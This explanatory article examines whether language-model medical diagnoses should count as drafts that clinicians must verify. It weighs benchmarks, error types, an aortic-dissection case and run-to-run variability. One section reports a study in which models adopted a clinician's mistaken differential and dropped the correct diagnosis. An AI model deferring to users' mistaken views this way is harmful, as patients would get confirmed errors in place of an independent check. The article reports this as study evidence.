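# Should a language model's diagnosis count only as a draft? Human verification in high-stakes medicine

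## What it means to treat a model's diagnosis as a draft

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can take a description of a patient's symptoms and produce a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Doctors and patients already use models this way, and the models now do as well as physicians or better on many written tests of diagnosis. Medical bodies have nonetheless mostly settled on the rule that a clinician must check what a model produces before it affects a patient, which means the model's diagnosis counts only as a draft.

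The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls the rule "physician-in-the-loop". A licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, "before they shape clinical care". The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, a release from its 2026 annual meeting, likewise states that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously.

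In July 2025, two researchers in Stockholm, Moëll and Sand Aronsson, made a more detailed proposal in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*. They assume that clinicians and patients will use these models with or without permission, so they apply the public health idea behind needle exchanges, which is to make a risky practice safer when a ban would only hide it. Under their proposal, a qualified clinician must review, edit and validate all clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it. Hospitals would write standard procedures for checking that output against guidelines, the research literature or the patient's record. The proposal lists autonomous diagnosis among high-risk or prohibited uses. Moëll and Sand Aronsson call this arrangement a "sensible default" but do not present it as permanent, since they expect autonomous systems to enter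 healthcare as the technology improves.

### How a clinician and a model each reach a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an influential American report on diagnostic error, describes diagnosis as a loop. The clinician takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests and perhaps consults a colleague, then forms a working diagnosis. This is often a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Each new finding makes some conditions more likely and others less likely, and the list shortens. Once one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate accounts for all the signs, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single disease could explain the case. The National Academies call this step diagnostic verification and consider it most important before a risky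 test or treatment. Clinicians don't need to be certain before they treat, only sure enough to choose well, and the patient's response becomes further evidence.

A language model works from the information it is given, such as typed symptoms, clinic notes, laboratory results and sometimes images. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Newer models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some can search guidelines or ask the patient questions. Because the draw involves chance, the same case can get different answers on different runs (see the section on reproducibility).

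The difference between a clinician and a model that matters for the draft rule is their access to evidence. A clinician who doubts the working diagnosis can go back to the bedside and feel for a pulse, while a model can at most request that finding from a person or a device. If neither supplies it, the model still generates an answer, which reads just as fluently as one that includes the finding.

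### The draft role and its neighbours

A model's output counts as a draft when it has no effect on a patient until a qualified clinician has verified and adopted it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google to meet this condition. The model interviews the patient by text, while a second program screens each reply and removes any individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. Before the patient is told any diagnosis, a primary care physician reviews the note alongside the full transcript, edits it as needed, and either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

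When a model's diagnosis is treated as a draft, nothing reaches the patient unless a clinician looks at it. Under *supervised action*, some of the output reaches the patient even if the clinician never looks at it. Vedadi and colleagues note that nurse practitioners and physician assistants often see patients with considerable autonomy while a physician remains accountable for the care. Much of what they do takes effect before the physician reviews it, if the physician reviews it at all. In *autonomous use*, the output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) mentions a pilot of autonomous prescribing in Utah while reporting the American Medical Association's response to such systems.

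When a model gives a *second opinion*, the clinician has already reached a diagnosis, which stands if the clinician ignores the model. A second opinion is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first, and clinicians can compromise that independence without noticing. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published case records to eight models in 21 configurations, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, the share of runs in which the model's differential had at least three items in common with an expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the model had the expert's list. When the attached list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was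 almost 30 points for GPT-4o, by now an old model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. If a doctor types "I think this is an embolism" and the model agrees, its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Defining a model's output as a draft limits what it can authorise, but the output can still influence care without anyone signing off on it. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor enters a patient's atypical chest pain into a general-purpose model. The model ranks muscle pain and anxiety highest, the doctor puts off the blood test for heart damage, and the heart attack is diagnosed late. The unverified list causes harm by delaying the test through automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself.

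### Unverified, wrong and uncertain

People often confuse three properties of a diagnosis. A diagnosis is *wrong* if the patient does not have the disease, *uncertain* if the available evidence leaves other explanations open, and *unverified* if nobody has checked it. None of these implies another. Most unverified diagnoses from a good model are right, and a verified diagnosis can still be wrong because the evidence used to check it may be misleading. A model can also state a wrong answer with complete confidence. The draft rule applies to every unverified diagnosis, even one that is correct and well supported, so people can defend the rule without believing that models are usually wrong.

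Verification means checking an output against evidence outside it: the patient, the record, a test or a cited source. Sign-off means formally approving the output. Moëll and Sand Aronsson imagine a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who receives a model-written discharge summary that lists a discontinued drug as current. The hurried resident skims the summary and signs it. The patient's own doctor continues the drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. The resident signed off without verifying the summary, and nothing in the file would distinguish that signature from one given after a careful review.

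Most policies nominally require a review but record only a signature. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in these arrangements the "final filter" and cautions that this approach assumes people review machine output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

### High stakes, and a patient with chest pain

A diagnosis is high-stakes when an error can cause death or lasting harm and may not come to light in time to correct it. Lopez and colleagues graded the severity of the harm an error can cause on a World Health Organization scale of mild, moderate, severe and death. The stakes also depend on whether anyone can undo the harm and how much time remains to discover the mistake. Mistaking an underactive thyroid for depression, for example, can cause months of poor health, but a later blood test will usually expose the error while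 treatment still works.

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. A blood test shows a high level of D-dimer, a fragment released when clots break down. Given a summary of the case, a model drafts "pulmonary embolism, start anticoagulation". A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, and anticoagulants are drugs that hinder clotting. But the patient has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner lining of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of its wall apart. Anticoagulants can make the bleeding worse, and the wrong diagnosis delays the operation the patient may need.

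Doctors made this mistake long before language models existed. Davis, Grossman and colleagues (2005) warned in *The inadvertent administration of anticoagulants to ED patients* that a dissection can look like an embolism or a heart attack and that anticoagulation may harm such patients. *How to prevent inadvertent emergency anticoagulation in acute type A aortic dissection* reports their finding that nine of 44 patients with a dissection had received drugs of this kind by mistake, and that two of the three who had both heparin (an anticoagulant) and aspirin died. These numbers are far too small to give a death rate, but they show that the error is not rare.

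The case meets all three conditions. The harm can be a fatal bleed, which doctors cannot reverse. It can also happen quickly. RCEMLearning, a British teaching site for emergency medicine, puts mortality for an unoperated dissection of the ascending aorta at 1–2% per hour. At that rate, if a reviewer finds the error six hours late, about 6 to 11 of every 100 such patients will have died.

### Four strengths of check

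The weakest check is to read the draft for plausibility, asking whether it is coherent and whether a competent colleague might have written it. This would catch an absurd dose or a treatment that does not match the diagnosis, but it would miss the dissection because the draft is entirely reasonable. RCEMLearning reports about 25,000 hospital admissions a year for pulmonary embolism in the UK, against some 1,200 patients with a dissection who live long enough to be admitted, so an embolism is the better guess by about twenty to one. Reading for plausibility is also not verification as defined above, since the reviewer consults nothing about the patient beyond the output.

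A reviewer who *checks the sources* looks up the guideline or study behind the draft, which exposes invented references and outdated advice. Looking up the treatment would not reveal a problem here, because the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) does recommend oral anticoagulants for eligible patients with an embolism. Looking up the diagnosis is more useful. In the full text of the same guideline, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism in Adults*, Creager (2026) notes that many of the symptoms are non-specific, that fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for an embolism turn out to have one, and that a raised D-dimer calls for imaging to confirm or exclude it. A careful reviewer would see that the draft had skipped a step, but could not learn from any guideline that this patient's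 aorta has torn.

*Checking against the patient and the record* can reveal that fact. The clinician compares blood pressure in both arms, feels the pulses, listens for a new heart murmur and checks the chest X-ray for a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds the aorta. Halefoglu (2012), in *CT Diagnosis of a Thoracic Aort Aneurysm with Type B Aortic Dissection*, describes a 54-year-old man with chest pain, a high D-dimer and a widened mediastinum on X-ray. His doctors still read the case as an embolism and ordered a CT scan to look for the clot. The scan showed clear lung arteries and a dissected aorta.

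This check has limits too. ACEP Now's *How to avoid missing an aortic dissection* reports that 7% of dissections come with none of the classic signs: tearing pain, a widened mediastinum, or a difference in pulse or blood pressure. A test can also support the wrong answer. *Aortic Dissection With Pseudoaneurysm Formation Masquerading as Pulmonary Embolism* (Wang, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes a 75-year-old woman whose lung scan showed greatly reduced blood flow on the right side, as a large embolism would produce. Her doctors gave her heparin and put off CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels using injected dye, out of concern for her transplanted kidneys. The real cause was a dissection with a blood-filled bulge pressing on the artery to that lung. She died soon after they found it.

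It also matters whether the reviewer can examine the patient or only read the record. The physician who oversees the Google system gets a complete transcript of the text conversation, but no findings from a physical examination, such as the patient's pulse. In the chest-pain case, that physician would do best to withhold approval and have someone examine the patient at once.

The strongest check is an *independent diagnosis*. The clinician takes the history, examines the patient and writes a differential before reading the model's draft, so the draft cannot narrow the search. The clinician then compares the two. *How to prevent inadvertent emergency anticoagulation in acute type A aortic dissection* describes a 64-year-old man who was treated for a heart attack and died 60 hours after his pain began. It recommends scoring every such patient for the risk of dissection before giving anticoagulants.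 This man's score would have put him in the high-risk group and sent him straight to a scan of the aorta.

But clinicians working alone often miss aortic dissection. *Misdiagnosis of aortic dissection* (2022), a systematic review of 12 studies with 1,663 patients, found an overall misdiagnosis rate of 33.8%. A clinician's independent diagnosis can reveal a model's error only if the two diagnoses differ, so it doesn't help when the same misleading symptoms have led both to the same wrong answer. Making an independent diagnosis also takes the clinician about as long as working without the model.

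### The two arguments

The case for the draft rule in high-stakes diagnosis rests on five premises.

1. Models make errors that nobody can foresee case by case.
2. A good average does not certify a single answer. On the British figures above, a system that answered "embolism" for every patient admitted with either disease would be right about 95% of the time and would miss every dissection.
3. Clinicians can catch the errors.
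4. Checking prevents more harm than it causes, counting delays and correct answers that reviewers wrongly overturn.
5. A person must answer for the diagnosis. The World Medical Association assigns final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment to the physician.

The opposing view is that a system with a measured and monitored error rate should act without sign-off where the evidence supports it. Its proponents argue that on some tasks a model alone now makes no more errors than a clinician, or than a clinician reviewing a model. Reviewers miss many of the errors they are there to find and replace some right answers with wrong ones. Review also takes time from people who are in short supply, and patients are harmed by waiting or by getting no diagnosis at all, which Moëll and Sand Aronsson themselves count against not using models. Medicine already tolerates a known rate of error elsewhere.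 Creager gives 2% as the accepted failure rate for tools that rule out an embolism, and doctors can skip the scan when a patient without a high clinical probability has a low enough D-dimer. Finally, developers and hospitals can answer for a system's performance without a doctor approving each case. The World Medical Association partly agrees, accepting that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, provided a human remains accountable.

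The two sides can agree on the first two premises and still disagree about the conclusion. Models make mistakes, which is a reason to want a check, but this doesn't show that the available check works. That depends on the third and fourth premises, which are claims about clinicians and hospitals more than about software. The fifth premise could hold even if those two failed, but on its own it would only justify asking for a doctor's signature, which a doctor can give without verifying anything.

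## How often models misdiagnose, and what kind of errors remain

The first premise of the case for the draft rule is that models make errors that nobody can foresee case by case. The errors are easy to confirm. On difficult published cases, one of the best-documented systems gives a wrong diagnosis about one time in six, although physicians do far worse on the same cases. Whether anyone can foresee the errors is harder to test, because an accuracy figure gives the number of wrong answers but doesn't identify them.

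### Solving a case one question at a time

Most tests of diagnosis give the model a complete case, with the useful findings already picked out. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces a test in which the model has to look for them. It uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects such cases because they are hard and instructive. The model or physician being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask about the history or examination, order a specific test, or commit to a single final diagnosis.

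A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and releases only the findings that a request would produce in a clinic. If someone orders a test missing from the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. An earlier version replied "not available", which hinted to participants that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave the diagnosis away. A third model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. An answer counts as correct if it scores 4 or above, the level at which the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

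The test also measures cost in dollars. Each round of questions and examination counts as one physician visit and costs $300. A program converts every medical test ordered into a standard American billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. The total leaves out delay, discomfort and the risk of invasive procedures.

The Microsoft system, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), has one language model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and a fifth checks the reasoning for consistency.

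*Science* published the full study on 22 October 2026. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the main result as 83% correct for the system and 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the same paper, adds that GPT-5 scored 78.9% alone and 83.2% inside MAI-DxO, while physicians without reference materials scored about 22%. It also reports that on a second set of 325 emergency patients, the system scored about 80% and physicians about 47%.

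The restrictions on the physicians account for some of this gap. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 American and British doctors worked alone through a text chat. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because the answers were online. The doctors got 19.9% of the cases right on average, and the best of them got 41%. Allowing references in the later study raised the physicians' score by about 14 percentage points, which still left them far behind. But all the doctors in the 2025 study were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a hospital team.

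Physicians compare better on cost. DoNews reports an average of $8,409 per case for GPT-5 alone, $5,430 for MAI-DxO and $4,725 for physicians with references. A version of MAI-DxO with a spending limit cost $2,241 and diagnosed 80.9% of cases correctly. Without such a limit, models may order far more than doctors would. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a comparison over 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those chosen by physicians.

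The journal cases also cannot reveal excess testing. Every patient in them is seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. In primary care, where many patients have minor complaints, such false diagnoses would affect more people than missed rare diseases would.

### Emergency patients at three stages of care

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internists, using the real, unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the internists worked from the text of the records at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, they each listed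 up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and for most lists they said they could not tell.

At triage, o1's list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The figures were 72.4%, 61.8% and 52.6% at the second stage, and 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7% at admission. The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the record held the least information, but the sample was so small that this lead amounted to nine patients. By admission it had shrunk to two. The two scorers gave identical marks only 54% of the time, so small differences mean little.

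The task was also narrower than emergency care. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to a press release claiming that the model beat doctors at emergency room decisions. The model had produced second opinions, and nobody acted on them. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go before they know the diagnosis.

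The error rate depends as much on what counts as a correct answer as on which model is used. Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early release of o1, 143 of the *New England Journal* cases with all the information up front. Its first-ranked diagnosis was right in 52% of them, which is the relevant figure for a patient whose treatment follows from the top line of the draft. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere on its list in 78.3% of cases, and the figure rises to 97.9% if lists that were only close or helpful also count.

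These error rates probably overstate those of current models on the same material, because the models tested are old. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models had replaced it before their paper appeared. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is no longer the newest either. On the stepwise journal cases, without orchestration, GPT-4o scored 49.3%, o3 78.6% and GPT-5 78.9%. Because o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same, a new release may not always remove a large share of the remaining errors.

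### How often physicians are wrong

A model's error rate supports having physicians check its diagnoses only if physicians would do better, and on these tests they mostly do not. The comparison depends heavily on which patients the researchers choose. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 patients, most of whom fell ill as small children. Their search for a diagnosis lasted a median of 7.6 years. Two models found the diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of these cases, and clinical review found it in 5.6%. The table gives the share of cases in which models and physicians failed.

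| Cases | Model wrong | Physicians wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases, step by step | 17% (MAI-DxO with GPT-5) | 64% with references, 78% without | DoNews |
| 325 emergency patients | about 20% (MAI-DxO) | about 53% | DoNews |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | 33% (o1) | 45% and 50% | Brodeur and colleagues |
| The same 76, at admission | 18% (o1) | 21% and 30% | Brodeur and colleagues |
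| 90 patients with undiagnosed disease | 87% and 90% | 94% | *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* |

None of the rates in the table is the error rate of ordinary care. Emergency physicians do not misdiagnose half their patients. The internists in Boston worked from notes about people they had never met and could not examine them or order tests, and the journal cases are hard by design. Error rates in practice vary just as much with the disease. For aortic dissection, the systematic review described in the previous section found that clinicians misdiagnosed about a third of patients. The table does show that, given the same written information, the models failed less often than the physicians in every row. Trials of physicians using models address whether a physician who checks a model's answer fails less often than either alone.

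### Errors that an average hides

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong answers from seven models about patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. Most of the stronger models' errors involved findings that were in the case. GPT-4o ignored a key clue in 72.9% of its errors and misread one in 18.8%, while missing medical knowledge explained only 4.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread a clue in 54.7% of its errors and ignored one in 39.1%. Language models also sometimes invent findings, which could support a wrong diagnosis. Both models are old, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

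A reviewer can catch an invented finding by comparing the draft with the patient's chart, but an ignored clue doesn't appear in the draft at all. In the chest-pain case, if the notes recorded a weak pulse in one arm and the model overlooked it, the draft would still list pulmonary embolism with a tidy justification, and the reviewer would have to go back to the notes to see the problem.

*Early narrowing* means settling on one explanation while others are still open. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models three times on each of 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves from the differential diagnosis through testing to the final diagnosis and treatment. Overall accuracy was 81% to 90%, and the models did best on the final diagnosis, but they often failed more than 80% of the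 questions that asked for a differential. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on single answers too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The 80% figure overstates the problem. An answer counted as a failure if it left out one correct condition or included one incorrect one, so a list of five diagnoses with four right would fail. In the study's regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, a real but much smaller gap. Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off and did not report physicians' scores on the same questions.

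Individual cases give more direct evidence of narrowing. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without orchestration, o3 pursued a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked early on whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. DoNews reports a similar case from the *Science* paper. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disease in a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth, while MAI-DxO connected the symptoms to stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit and tested for scurvy. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because the developers picked them. They do show that a model can have the knowledge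 to solve a case and still miss the answer because of the order in which it looks for evidence.

*Misjudged urgency* can harm patients even when the diagnosis is roughly right. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared models on the same written cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 classified urgency correctly in 93.1% of the English cases and 86.7% of the Polish ones. Llama 3.3, an older open model, scored 93.1% and 75.9%. None of the differences between languages was statistically significant, but the study had limited power to detect them. Even at 93.1% accuracy, a model misjudges the urgency of about one case in 15. An accuracy score also gives the same weight to sending home a patient with a torn aorta as to sending a patient with a cold to hospital.

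Brodeur and colleagues looked separately at diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. In teaching cases at first presentation, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses. But in the worst quarter of cases the share was 62% or less, and the model did not do significantly better than GPT-4, experienced physicians or doctors in training. Its clear advantage on other tasks did not extend to these diagnoses, where the case for treating its output as a draft is strongest.

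An average can also obscure serious errors when they are rare. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 outputs from a system for primary care in Africa. The differential diagnosis was strong in 83% of them and incomplete in 15%. Only 24 outputs, or 1.6%, had major gaps in reasoning or misleading information. At that rate, a clinic seeing 60 patients a day would get about one such output daily. One of the 24 failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, a possible sign of a pregnancy growing outside the womb. The system also caught problems that clinicians had missed, such as anaemia in a woman whose only recorded diagnosis was a runny nose.

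### What a written case leaves out

In a text-only test, a clinician has already done much of the diagnostic work by examining the patient, choosing which findings to record and translating the patient's account into medical language. Brodeur and colleagues note that their comparison excluded scans and anything a doctor would notice in the room, such as how distressed the patient is. They add that clinicians clean up most benchmark cases, which may make models look better than they would on messy records. Their emergency cases were not cleaned up in this way, but they still left out scans and bedside observations.

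Models may be getting better at interpreting images. Rao and colleagues found that several newer models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, did better on questions with images than on text-only ones, but these were selected images from teaching cases.

The stepwise test covers more than a fixed case because the model must choose what to ask. But the model never has to cope with missing data. If it requests the blood pressure in both arms, it immediately gets both readings. In a hospital, a nurse may have measured only one arm, the scanner may be busy, or the patient may not remember which drugs they take. The made-up results also leave out failed tests and wrongly recorded values.

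The test also doesn't show whether a patient's own theory could lead a model astray. The gatekeeper answers questions about the history in neutral clinical language, so no simulated patient insists that the pain is only a pulled muscle. There is some reason to think such insistence would matter, since Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken list could sway some models. A convinced patient exerts similar pressure, and when a system interviews patients directly, no clinician is there to discount their theories. Microsoft's next planned study, again at Beth Israel Deaconess, will have real patients talk to MAI-DxO and compare its triage judgments with those of physicians.

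### Telling the wrong answers apart

Models predictably make more errors on some kinds of case than on others. In Boston, o1's failure rate fell from 33% at triage to 18% at admission as more information entered the record, and both models failed on almost every patient with an undiagnosed childhood disease. A hospital could use such figures to decide which kinds of case most need a physician's attention, but it would still need a way to tell which answers within each group are wrong.

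A model's stated confidence helps a reviewer find errors only if it is clearly lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 83 of 100 cases right and states 83% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the 17 errors.

Nori and colleagues describe MAI-DxO as committing to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold, and otherwise continuing to ask questions and order tests. If it followed that rule throughout, its wrong answers passed the same threshold as its right ones. Raising the threshold might remove some errors, but it would also require more tests and leave more cases for a person to decide.

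Models can be good at a related task, estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's estimates in five primary care cases with those of 553 clinicians. The clinicians' estimates varied much more, and in a case of suspected poor blood supply to the heart, the model's estimate after the test was substantially better than theirs. This is useful for interpreting a test, but it does not show that a model can detect when its own diagnosis is wrong.

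Asking a second model may not show whether a diagnosis is correct. Rao and colleagues found that some cases were difficult for models from every developer, so two models can agree because they share a weakness. Rerunning the same model is not a simple check either, because its answers can vary between runs.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise than many defenders of the draft rule start from, which is that a substantial minority of a good model's diagnoses are wrong and accuracy scores do not identify them in advance. It no longer supports the claims that the model's diagnoses are usually unreliable or that an unaided physician reading the same notes would generally do better. If 17% of diagnoses are wrong and nothing flags them, a reviewer has to check 100 drafts to find the 17 wrong ones, and any change to the diagnosis in the other 83 would make it worse.

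## Why the same case can get different answers

A doctor who submits the same chest-pain summary to a language model twice may get "pulmonary embolism" the first time and "aortic dissection" the second. An accuracy score doesn't show how consistent a model's answers are. A model that scores 80% might get the same fifth of patients wrong every time, or it might get any patient wrong one time in five. Running a case again can expose the second kind of error but not the first.

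### What counts as the same answer

Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same answer when given the same input again under identical conditions. Reproducibility is how consistently it gives the same answer when something that should not matter changes, such as the wording of the request, the software or the model version. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from draft guidance by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US.

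Neither definition specifies what counts as "the same answer". "Pulmonary embolism" and "most likely a clot in the lung" share no important words but lead to the same treatment. "Start heparin now" and "don't start heparin now" differ by one word but lead to opposite actions. It helps to check separately whether the wording, the diagnosis or the recommended action has changed.

Two answers can also agree on the broad category of illness but differ on the exact diagnosis. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,034 symptom descriptions with some symptoms held back. Without follow-up questions, the models' first answers were in the right broad category in 75% to 84% of cases but matched the exact diagnosis in at most 11%. Two runs of such a model could often give different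 exact diagnoses but seldom different categories.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is random sampling, the chance draw that picks each new word or word fragment, called a token. The model computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) ÷ Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here *v* is the token in question, the sum runs over all candidates *u*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is about to name the diagnosis, and "embolism" scores 2 while "dissection" scores 1, with no other serious candidate. The software picks "embolism" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0 it skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token, so the patient with the torn aorta would get the wrong diagnosis every time. Each token also affects the scores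 of the ones after it, so a different draw early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different diagnosis at the end.

Runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though they should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. One doctor's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but once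 one token changes, everything after it can change.

Two experiments confirm that a model can answer the same request differently when it is handling other requests. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent a request 20 times in each of twelve setups at temperature 0. With no other traffic, every setup returned 20 identical texts. With other requests in progress, four of the twelve returned more than one version. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested a remedy called batch-invariant processing, which keeps the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size. With eight senders working at once and the remedy on, an open model gave the expected output in all 350 runs. With the remedy off, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the conclusion on five. The remedy made the runs take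 18% longer. Suzuki works for a company that sells a system of this kind, and nobody outside the company has yet repeated the work.

Hardware and software builds cause rounding differences too. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) gave small medical models 91 multiple-choice questions on childhood hormone disorders at temperature 0. They then repeated the test with a newer build of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's processors. The four best models chose the same answer both times on only 45% to 75% of questions, although their accuracy changed by at most 4.4 percentage points. The repeat test also used a different processor, so the study can't separate the two effects. The models were also weak, answering about a third of the questions correctly when guessing would get a fifth right.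 A model that is close to guessing has many near-ties, where rounding can change the answer. When Suzuki changed the processor but not the software, 30 of 650 conclusions changed on identical requests.

A model's answer can change with the wording or order of the prompt, even when the medical content stays the same. When D'Amario and colleagues made minor changes to the syntax of their instructions, three of the better models gave matching answers on 52% to 70% of questions. When they removed the letters A to E from the answer options, the same models matched on 48% to 51%. Accuracy did not change significantly in either test. They also asked the best model, HuatuoGPT-o1, to choose between its own explanation and an expert's on 59 questions it had got wrong. On 19 of them, it chose the expert's explanation when the two were shown in one order but not in the other.

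Patients' own phrasing can change which diseases a model lists. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite patients' online questions as neutral medical descriptions with the same clinical content. Across several leading models, the rewritten questions produced shorter differentials with a larger share of plausible diagnoses, but the lists also left out more of the highly likely conditions and more of those that are dangerous to miss. Language models compiled the reference lists for this comparison, and clinicians checked only samples of the models' judgements. If the finding holds, tidying up a patient's account before it reaches the model can change the diagnoses it lists, even when no facts are lost. A summary of the chest-pain case, for example, might lead the model to leave out the dissection.

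The last source of variation is the provider. Companies that host models update them, change how they serve them and retire old versions, sometimes on a few months' notice. Suzuki cites cases in which a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, and may have observed one. Within a single day, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same conclusion in all five runs of every request. The next day, its conclusion differed on one or two requests, depending on which Google service delivered it. A hospital that tested it for only one day would have found no variation in its conclusions.

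### What a hospital can control

The answer depends mostly on whether the hospital rents access to a model or runs one on its own servers.

| Source of variation | Rented model | Model on the hospital's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Often no control | Set the temperature to 0 |
| Other users' requests | No control | Use batch-invariant processing, if the software supports the model |
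| Processor and software build | No control | Fix both and record them |
| Wording and order | Use a standard template, though free text will still vary | The same |
| Model version | Name a version where possible, retest regularly | Keep a copy of the model |

Suzuki's measurements show that customers may have little control over sampling. The study covered 14 deployments, each a model reached through a particular service, such as GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI or through Microsoft Azure. Eight refused a request for temperature 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature 0 through both of its services. It still changed its conclusion on four of 70 requests through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. That difference could be chance, but the full text changed on 31 requests through one service and two through the other, a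 difference very unlikely to be chance. A hospital therefore needs to record more than the model's name to be able to repeat its own test.

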